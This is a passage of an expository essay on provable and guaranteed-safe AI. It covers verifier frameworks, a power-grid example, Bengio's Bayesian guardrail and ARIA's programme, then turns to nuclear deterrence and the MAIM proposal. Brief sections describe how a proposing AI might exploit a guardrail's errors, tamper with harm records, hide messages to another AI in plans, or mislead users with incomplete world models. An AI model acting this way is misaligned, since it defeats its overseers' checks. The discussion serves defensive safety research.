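Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path that guarantees control, which is close to true by definition. Their stronger claim is that proof is probably the only way to avoid an existential risk. To support it, they would have to show that an AI without a proof is likely to escape control in practice, and the completeness theorem does not help with that.

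### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible approach. Its 17 authors include Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. The framework has three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier, which checks that the AI's behaviour satisfies the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

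In this framework the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that checking outputs will often be easier than understanding the network. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and you need only the rules to check whether a move is legal.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing, and the authors think strong guarantees need at least level 8.

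### An AI that runs a power grid

Electricity grids must keep supply and demand in balance every second. If a power station fails and nothing replaces its output, automatic switches disconnect customers, and the failure may spread into a blackout. Grid operators therefore pay other plants to stand by. This reserve is expensive, so an AI that could predict when the grid needs less of it would save money.

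Suppose ten power stations of equal size supply a region, and an AI plans how much reserve to hold in each hour of the coming year. The regulator will accept one blackout in a century, so the specification is

*P*<sub>M</sub>(blackout within a year) ≤ 0.01

In the world model M, each station has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, the failures are independent, and engineers restore the supply before the next hour begins. A blackout happens if more stations fail in the same hour than the reserve can replace. If human experts have audited the whole model, it is at level 3. A simulator that a neural network learned from data and that nobody could inspect would be at level 1.

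The verifier then has to check the AI's plan. If the plan always includes enough reserve to replace one station, a blackout requires at least two failures in the same hour. Ten stations make 45 pairs, and the chance that both stations in a given pair fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001. The probability of a blackout in one hour is therefore at most

45 × 0.0001<sup>2</sup> = 0.00000045

A year has 8,760 hours, so the yearly probability is at most 8,760 × 0.00000045, or about 0.004, and the plan passes. If the AI saves money by holding no reserve on quiet nights, a single failure would cause a blackout, with a chance of about 1 in 1,000 in each of those hours. Ten such hours would use up the year's allowance, and the verifier would reject the plan.

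This calculation gives an upper limit on the true probability in the model, which is level 9. It is also short enough for a person to follow, as level 10 requires. The specification is only at level 3, a handwritten rule about one limited property, and it has a loophole. An AI could prevent blackouts by deliberately disconnecting half the region whenever demand was high. To close the loophole, the engineers would have to count that as a blackout too.

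If the verifier rejects a plan, nobody can just switch the controller off, because the grid still needs one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup, which here could be a simple program that always holds enough reserve for three stations. It would waste money, but engineers could verify it completely.

### When the stations fail together

The weakest assumption in this model is that the stations fail independently. On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a power line north of London, and within two minutes an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators had disconnected. Britain lost nearly 1,900 megawatts of supply, but its grid operator held about 1,000 in reserve, and more than a million customers lost power.

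Engineers could try to estimate how often a storm disables two stations at once, but they would have little data. The framework lets them avoid the estimate by using a more cautious model, in which any two stations may fail during a storm. The model gives no probability for this, so the verifier has to use the worst case.

Suppose there are 50 stormy hours a year. Reserve for two stations is not enough, because one more failure among the other eight would cause a blackout. That adds 50 × 8 × 0.0001, or 0.04 blackouts a year, which is four times the limit. With reserve for three stations, two of the other eight would have to fail in the same hour, which adds only about 0.00001 blackouts a year. The AI must therefore hold three times as much reserve during storms, but the guarantee no longer depends on knowing how often storms disable two stations. The guarantee would still fail if a storm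 disabled four stations.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for a wrong model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the chance of error is one in a million per hour, the chance that the model holds for all 8,760 hours of a year is 0.999999 to the power of 8,760, or about 0.991, so the chance that it fails is almost 0.9 percent. Adding the 0.4 percent from the verifier's calculation brings the total above the 1 percent limit. By the rule of three, confirming such a low error rate from experience would take three million hours without an error, or about 340 years. As with the collider arguments, most of the risk comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a better verifier would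 not reduce that chance.

### Bengio's cautious committee

Engineers know roughly how often power stations fail, but an AI in less familiar surroundings would have to learn its world model from data. Several theories might fit that data about equally well. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a limit on harm that holds even though nobody knows which theory is true.

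They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. Following the majority is dangerous, because the person with the correct theory may be in the minority. But if even the most pessimistic member thinks an action is safe enough, then so does the one who is right. To stop far-fetched theories from blocking everything, Bengio and colleagues consult only theories that are still plausible given the data:

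*P*(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest *P*(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

They measure plausibility with Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicted the data. A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more likely theories.

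Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, and the chance that an action does harm is 0.1 percent under the first, 2 percent under the second and 50 percent under the third. The weighted average is 1.25 percent. If α is 0.05, the third theory is not plausible enough to count, and the limit is 2 percent. If α is 0.01, it counts, and the limit rises to 50 percent.

This guarantee can let very unlikely theories block an action. For the limit to hold at all times with probability 1 − δ, α must be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and we want 99 percent confidence, α must be below 1 in 100,000, so a theory with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being true could block an action.

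Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm pays a random reward whose average depends on ten hidden numbers, each either 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the most profitable arms the most dangerous. The AI gets up to 25 turns, and a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is too high.

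Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero, where the guarantee is strong, rejected almost every action, so the AI rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the AI often died. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories.

The limit also holds only if the true theory is among those considered. The researchers could ensure this with 1,024 theories of a gambling machine, but nobody can for the real world. Bengio and colleagues list relaxing this requirement among six open problems. Another is that exact calculations over so many theories would take far too long, so they expect to train a neural network to estimate the answers. The AI that proposes the actions might then learn to get them past the guardrail by exploiting the network's mistakes.

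A more hopeful result is that the guardrail may be able to stop an AI from tampering with the record of harm. As long as the recording equipment works, the theory "harm means that harm occurred" and the theory "harm means that the equipment recorded harm" fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both probably remain in the set of theories the guardrail checks. If tampering counts as a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any data distinguish the two theories.

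In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, and four of the paper's seven authors list it as an affiliation. LawZero set out to develop what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for AI agents. The bound shows what such a guardrail might calculate, but the guardrail would still need a workable definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues hope to learn one from instructions in ordinary language, treating each possible interpretation as another theory.

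### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, who published a long critique of both proposals in 2024, thinks their supporters underestimate the gap between symbols and the physical world. He notes that engineers formally verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk.

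Dickson's main example is the DNA machine. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. The body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even with a proof, a customer would not know whether the machine on the bench matched the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

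The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also objected to the DNA machine, saying that proving DNA safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had only ever meant a machine that provably makes nothing but the sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board, not one that works out which sequences are safe. This is a much easier task, and it also answers Dickson's point about simulating bodies. But Tegmark and Omohundro had written in 2023 that an AI should not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so the critics had not invented the stronger claim. With a list, the proof shows only that the machine keeps to it, and public safety depends on the board's judgement. The board would also have to consider whether someone could join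 permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, argued instead that a model does not have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it leaves out nothing that could happen. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating the whole body. Ammann acknowledged that even this is beyond current abilities. The test would also cover only infection, so it could miss a sequence that codes for a poison.

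The cautious grid model shows that Ammann's general point is right, at least for some systems. Engineers can guard against two simultaneous failures without knowing how likely they are, because they can still hold enough reserve to cover the worst case. If the model had to allow for anything a storm, a saboteur or a crowd might do, no amount of reserve would be enough.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification, but he also has a more general objection. With a world model and a verifier, he says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer safety researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

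Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They wrote that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. For example, an outsider could read the grid model, notice the assumption of independence and ask about lightning. But this is an advantage only if the model is short enough to read. A model that covered everything a general-purpose AI might do could be as hard to audit as the AI.

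They also argue that an AI capable enough to threaten humanity would have to predict the world reliably to carry out its plans, so adequate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because the AI would only need to predict what matters to one successful plan, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way the AI could cause harm. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in weights that nobody can read.

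### How much certainty is enough?

Another reply addressed Dickson's assumption that supporters wanted failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal methods, pointed out that the 2024 framework allows limits on the probability of failure, and even estimates of it, provided that the estimates approach the right answer at a known rate with more computation. In the grid example, the verifier could simulate the plan instead of analysing it. By the rule of three, 300 simulated years without a blackout would put the risk below 1 percent a year with 95 percent confidence, and more years without one would lower the limit further.

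Dickson answered that such estimates are of little use against the most serious threats, because even a 1 percent chance that a machine will make a deadly pathogen is far too high. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50 percent confidence would need almost as detailed a model as one with 99 percent.

Whether an estimate is good enough depends on what causes the failures. Storms arrive regardless of when the operator's plan is weakest, so a limit of 1 percent is roughly accurate. But someone who wants a pathogen will keep sending requests to the DNA machine until one works. Martínez Suñé's reply therefore succeeds for a grid that faces only weather and wear, while Dickson's answer holds for the DNA machine.

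The AI that proposes the plans could also be an adversary. It might hide a message to another AI, or a deliberate weakness, in a plan that passes every check. Ammann proposes setting it a task with only one correct answer, such as finding the cheapest plan that meets the specification, and requiring a proof that no other answer exists. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. The defence is clever, but it suits only tasks that people can state that precisely.

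Ammann accepts such restrictions. She recommends the approach for grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She hopes that many narrow applications, each with its own model, would add up to broad coverage.

Hatfield-Dodds has complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood tasks when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He also doubts that people will stick to narrow tools. In his view, someone can turn a tool into an agent simply by asking it which action would be best, having a robot carry out the answer, and repeating the process.

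The complaint about feasibility and necessity is the most damaging of these criticisms, because none of the replies resolves it. A verified grid controller would make the grid safer, but it would do nothing about an unverified AI that another company runs. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this by requiring all powerful hardware to run only proved code. That would take a worldwide agreement as well as a technical advance.

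### ARIA changes course

ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, tried to provide the missing demonstration. Dalrymple designed it and published the original plan in early 2024. Researchers would build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to use those tools, and show that the combination could do valuable work where safety matters. An AI would act only through a gatekeeper, which would check its proposals against a specification. ARIA hoped that successful examples would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

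In 2025 the agency cancelled the main machine-learning phase close to the application deadline. Dalrymple explained the decision that November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund. He told colleagues that he would probably not select any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop the phase at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should. The £18 million set aside for the phase went to the tools instead.

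If anything, this decision suggests that one obstacle to verified AI is shrinking, because AI systems are learning to write proofs faster than Dalrymple had assumed. It is not evidence that verified AI is infeasible. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to want the tools for training. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may find ways to cheat on them, but a proof has to cover every case. People would still have to check the specification and the world model.

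In January 2026 Dalrymple warned that the science needed to guarantee that advanced AI systems are reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure to build them. He thought the next best thing was to control the systems and limit the damage they might do. His forecast leaves open whether the guarantees could exist with another 20 years of work. It carries some weight because he had built a research programme on the hope that the science would arrive in time.

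By May 2026 Ammann had become the programme's director. Her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, says the programme changed course because of the speed of AI progress and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers "has become less likely", so it now aims to make society more resilient. The second reason is political, since even a perfect gatekeeper would not protect people from developers who chose not to use it.

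The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where the seL4 kernel and DARPA's helicopter have shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems once communicated over their own wires but now use the internet. A firewall operates in a much simpler environment than a chatbot, because an engineer can specify exactly which messages it should let through.

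This is a smaller goal than the original one. A verified firewall would protect a power station from a hostile AI as it would from a human hacker, without making the AI any safer. However, the power station's owner can install it without the AI developer's cooperation.

Ammann still intends to pursue controllers for physical systems, including grid balancing, and puts the potential benefit in such fields at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. She doubts that anyone can write a direct proof that a neural network will keep a grid stable, and proposes certificates instead. A certificate is a mathematical function that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that the system is safe.

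For example, British generators turn at a speed that gives the current a frequency of 50 hertz. Suppose a controller removes at least a fifth of any deviation from 50 each second, while new disturbances add at most 0.1 hertz. If the deviation is no more than 0.5 hertz now, then a second later it is at most

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5

So the deviation never exceeds 0.5 hertz, however long the controller runs. The certificate here is just the size of the deviation, and the proof works the same way as the one for the lift. For a real grid, which has thousands of interacting parts, Ammann plans to train a neural network to find a suitable function and have a small, trusted program check it.

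The programme's researchers also want a common mathematical language for software, machines and uncertain surroundings, and a database that accepts a new statement only if it comes with a proof. They want ways for a small group of people to review the specifications that large numbers of AI agents produce. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

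ARIA has not yet tested its original hypothesis. It has not built a gatekeeper for a powerful AI that then failed, and neither the November interview nor the new thesis reports one that worked. The change of course is therefore better evidence about time and politics than about what mathematics can do. It still weakens the case for relying on gatekeepers as the main protection against the AI systems of the next few years, because ARIA, their leading public sponsor, no longer expects the world to adopt them in time.

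The new plan also depends on how the AI systems doing the work behave. Ammann writes that the programme does not need to trust them blindly, but that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. An AI that wanted to mislead its users could not get a false proof past the checker, but it could mislead them by suggesting a world model that leaves something out, and a person would have to notice the omission.

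## Nuclear deterrence: safety without proof, resting on an opponent's choices

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other since the 1950s, and nobody has ever claimed to prove that they won't use them. Some people take the decades without a nuclear war as evidence that humanity can live with a dangerous technology without proof that it is safe. Others think it was mostly luck. The record covers two different problems: keeping bombs from exploding by accident, for which engineers work to numerical limits like those for airliners, and keeping governments from starting a war, which depends on what people on the other side want and believe.

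### A bomb that must not explode by accident

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell free and broke apart on the ground. The other behaved much as it would have in an attack, and its parachute opened. The Los Angeles Times reported in *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) that this bomb had four safety mechanisms, but one did not work in the air and the breakup disabled two more. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a single switch, set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Crews had found other bombs flying with that switch in the wrong position because of shorted wires or human error.

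Officials had trouble even agreeing on a limit. An early defence study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended at most 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. In 1968 Carl Walske, an assistant to the secretary of defense, set limits that the United States still uses in essentially the same form. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives them as follows, for a weapon that has not received its arming signals:

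- In normal conditions, the chance of a nuclear explosion is at most 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, such as a crash or a fire, it is at most 1 in a million per accident.
- If the weapon's ordinary explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT is at most 1 in a million. Engineers call this one-point safety.

By the rule of three, confirming the second limit from experience would take three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory where Weaver works, instead studied how the parts fail. They found that in a fire, circuit boards melted and made the wrong connections, and wires from opposite sides of the warhead could touch. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to convince managers and visiting officials of the danger.

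The design they proposed surrounds the critical parts with a barrier that keeps electricity out. The arming signal has to pass through a "strong link", a switch that responds only to one complicated pattern of pulses and locks permanently if it receives a wrong one. A "weak link", which the bomb needs in order to explode, melts or breaks before the barrier does. Weaver explains that if two such safety systems each fail in 1 accident in 1,000, and fail independently, both will fail in 1 in a million. But one cause might defeat both, as at Fukushima. If an unusual fire did so in 1 accident in 100,000, the total chance of both failing would rise to 11 in a million, eleven times the limit.

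No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, and the modern designs give good reason to expect that none will. But bomb engineers have two advantages that AI developers lack. They can say exactly what counts as a failure, down to the four pounds of TNT, and a bomb that does nothing is safe. Even so, the armed forces resisted some changes because every additional switch might stop the bomb from working when they wanted it to. In 1990, more than two decades after the engineers recommended the new design, only half the stockpile had it.

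A bomb that meets all of these limits will still explode if a president orders its use because of a mistaken warning.

### Retaliation as a margin

A country deters a nuclear attack mainly with its second-strike force, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could hit back. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, an attack would destroy 95 percent of them, and the prospect of 20 explosions is enough to deter the attacker. Fifty warheads would survive, so the safety factor is 2.5. If the attacker learns to destroy 99 percent, only ten would survive, and the factor falls to 0.5 even though the country still has 1,000 warheads. The Key Bridge lost its margin in a similar way as ships grew, but shipbuilders did not set out to reduce that margin, as an attacker does.

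The table shows why survival matters so much. Each number is country A's gain or loss, with 0 for peace and −100 for the destruction of its cities.

| Forces on both sides | A's choice | If B waits | If B strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive an attack | Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Would survive an attack | Strike | −100 | −100 |
| Would not survive an attack | Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Would not survive an attack | Strike | −10 | −50 |

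If both forces would survive a first strike, A never gains by striking, however much it distrusts B. If they would not, striking first destroys most of B's weapons and limits the damage to A. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is about to strike. A's expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 if it waits and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 if it strikes. A does better to strike, although it would much prefer peace. B can do the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. This is one reason why the two governments agreed in 1972 to restrict missile defences, since a country with good enough defences could strike first and survive the retaliation.

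The economist Thomas Schelling worked on a second weakness, which is that people may not believe the threat. Suppose the Soviet Union valued West Berlin at 3 on the same scale. The threat of an all-out war, in which it would lose 100, would be more than enough to protect the city. But the United States would also lose 100, so the Soviet leaders might expect the United States to back down. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes an alternative, "the threat that leaves something to chance". The United States does something that creates, for example, a 5 percent risk of a war that neither side chooses, instead of promising to start one. The Soviet Union then faces an average loss of 5, which is more than the city is worth to it, and the threat is much easier to believe.

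In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman points out that every tank commander there could have started a firefight, though none had the authority. He also quotes a warning in a 1995 report for the US nuclear command against appearing "too fully rational and cool-headed". Such a threat works only because the danger is real, so some of the safety it provides comes from accepting a small risk of catastrophe, a trade-off that bridge engineers don't face.

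### The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack may plan to launch them on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive. Its leaders then have at most about half an hour to decide, and possibly almost no time if the missiles come from a submarine near the coast.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the American warning centre in Colorado displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

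On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system showed five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to the radar crew like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached them. President Boris Yeltsin opened the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike, and waited until the rocket was clearly heading away from Russia.

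Someone caught the mistake each time, which suggests the checks were better than they sound, but all three alarms came when no attack seemed imminent. Officers who expected an attack might have interpreted the same signals differently. The procedures also change in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that in calm periods American officers needed matching signals from two kinds of sensor before treating a warning as highly credible, while in a crisis signals from one kind could be enough.

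### Estimates of the yearly risk

Hellman, who also helped invent public-key cryptography, was one of the first to apply the reactor analysts' method to nuclear war. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) describes how he split one route to war, a crisis over Cuba, into four steps. He estimated that events that could start such a crisis happen about 6 times in 100 years, and that one in three leads to a crisis. He put the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and the chance that this grows into full-scale war at the same range. Multiplying the low figures gives a 0.02 percent chance of full-scale war each year, and multiplying the high figures gives 0.5 percent. Hellman compares this risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

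Hellman later used a simpler argument that covers every route to nuclear war. A risk of 10 percent a year is too high to fit 66 years without one. A risk of 0.1 percent a year seems too low, because it implies that deterrence would last about 1,000 years on average. At the past rate, that period would include about 15 crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He therefore settles on about 1 percent a year.

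His conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at 1 in 100. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Bundy's figure gives a yearly risk of about 0.015 percent, and Kennedy's gives between 0.5 and 0.8 percent. One reason to prefer the higher figures is that neither man knew during the crisis that the Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. According to one crew member, a submarine captain ordered his men to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer calmed him down.

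Barrett and colleagues considered only wars that begin when the United States or Russia mistakes something for an attack. They built a fault tree and ran it 10,000 times with different inputs. The number of false alarms came from American records for 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 alarms a year needed a first check and no more than two a year reached the next stage. The median estimate of the chance of such a war was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch because of an alarm in a calm period, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

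The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues use a Bayesian formula that assigns an average probability of 1 / (*n* + 2) to an event that has not happened in *n* opportunities. If a leader has faced one serious alarm without launching, the formula gives a one in three chance of launching at the next. The researchers acknowledge that their method is weakest here, and they give more weight to ranges and trends than to any single result. They found that the median risk would fall by about two thirds if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, where a launch would leave more time to check the alarm. An error in the launch probability would affect the risk both before and after such a change, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either figure. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025)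 likewise suggests that forecasts could help judge measures to reduce the risk, as well as estimate its overall size.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) applied Bayes' theorem to three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. Lundgren concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50 percent, which is slightly over 1 percent a year.

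The three estimates agree more closely than we should expect from such poor data, but they are not independent. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and anyone who estimates this risk has to rely heavily on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The estimates also assume that the risk stays fairly steady. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk in the years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1 percent a year to about 17 percent.

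### What survival proves

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. For the 77 years since then, the method behind the rule of three gives the highest constant risk that the record does not rule out:

(1 − *p*)<sup>77</sup> = 0.05

The solution is *p* = 0.038, so with 95 percent confidence the risk has been below about 4 percent a year. This is a weak limit. At a true risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving for 77 years is 0.99<sup>77</sup>, or about 46 percent. At 0.1 percent a year it is about 93 percent. So if we first thought the two risks equally likely, the record should make us think the lower one only twice as likely as the higher. The difference matters because a child with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a 57 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war at the higher risk and an 8 percent chance at the lower.

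Survivorship may weaken the evidence further, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out about particle colliders. Imagine 1,000 planets with a 1 percent yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone, and 1,000 with a 0.1 percent risk. After 77 years, people would remain on about 461 of the riskier planets and 926 of the safer ones, and none of those planets would have had a nuclear war. If you regard yourself as a random survivor, you are about twice as likely to be on a safer planet as on a riskier one, just as in the ordinary calculation. But suppose there is only one planet and you take its inhabitants' survival as given. They would see no past nuclear war however high the risk was, so they could not use that record to estimate the risk.

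Philosophers have not agreed on which way of reasoning is right. The problem is smaller for nuclear war than for a collider that destroys the earth, because many people would probably survive a war and know that it had happened. Near misses also help, because people survive harmless false alarms and can count them, but it is less clear how much each one reveals. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* notes that some of the possible escalations in 1962 came from incomplete information and others from subordinates acting inappropriately, and treats it as arguable whether such episodes show how likely deterrence is to fail.

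### Sagan and Waltz

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan disagreed about whether luck had much to do with it. Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He reasoned that leaders often start conventional wars because they expect to win, but nobody can expect to gain from a war that destroys their own cities. Even a foolish leader can understand this. Even a small arsenal is enough to deter an attacker, who could never be sure of destroying every bomb.

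Sagan replied that organizations control the weapons and do not behave like one sensible person. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he examined American records and found many dangerous incidents that leaders had not known about or had not intended. On the worst day of the Cuban crisis, an American spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear missiles, which their pilots could have fired on their own.

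Waltz answered that none of these incidents had led to war, and that leaders become more careful as the danger grows. India and Pakistan fought a war in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan could point out that the weapons had not prevented the war, while Waltz could point out that neither side had let it escalate.

Waltz gives a good reason to expect few deliberate nuclear wars. He does much less to answer Sagan, because fear of retaliation does not prevent short circuits or navigation errors. After the Goldsboro accident, engineers changed the bombs because they did not want to rely again on a switch happening to work.

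### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that a country close to building a superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it controlled the system and everyone might die if it lost control. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expects this has little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the major powers.

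The sabotage could begin with spying and continue with hidden damage, such as corrupting a model's weights or making its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants would come next, then missiles, and finally threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps known in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

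For the threat to stop a project, its rivals need to

- find out that it exists and how far it has got
- recognize it as a bid for dominance
- be able to disable it in time
- convince its owners that they would attack
- prevent the attack from leading to a larger war.

If each of these five assumptions had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. The real chances are unknown and the assumptions are probably not independent, but the chance that all of the plan's assumptions hold cannot be higher than the chance that the least likely one does.

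Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, in part because progress towards superintelligence, unlike a missile launch, is not obvious. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected this objection. Frontier models need enormous data centres, and they think that one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. This is a fair answer on detecting a project, but a weaker one on determining its purpose. Suppose 1 in 50 large training runs is a bid for dominance, and spies flag 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the others. Of 50 runs, they would flag an average of 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.9 harmless ones, so about five alarms in six would be false.

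David Abecassis of MIRI objected to the timing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the point when AI systems begin to design their successors without people, but by then rivals may have very little time to react. Abecassis thought a workable line would have to come earlier. An earlier line would give more warning but also cover more projects that have nothing to do with dominance.

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to do. In the table above, countries whose forces would not survive an attack were in the same situation, and fear alone could justify a strike. Sabotage is also less final than a nuclear strike. A developer can restore weights from a backup and replace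 broken chips, so its rivals would have to keep attacking, and each attack could provoke retaliation.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to their critics later in 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that deterrence does not need perfectly clear lines or perfect information, and that the alternatives look worse. Nuclear history supports the first point, since governments have often left their opponents to guess what would trigger a response. Showing that MAIM is fragile does not refute the second, because an alternative such as a treaty without inspections might be more fragile still. But the critics are right that "assured" is too strong a word. MAIM lacks the simple threat and survivable forces of nuclear deterrence, which is dangerous even with them.

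Hendrycks and colleagues say in the original paper that a government could not easily protect its project by burying the data centre, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime. This argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge buildings. If better methods let a small, hidden data centre do the same work, rivals would have nothing obvious to watch or attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the standoff as temporary and hope that governments will use the time to agree on ways to check each other's projects. MAIM could therefore delay a superintelligence, but it would not make one safe.

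### Boaz Barak's argument from North Korea

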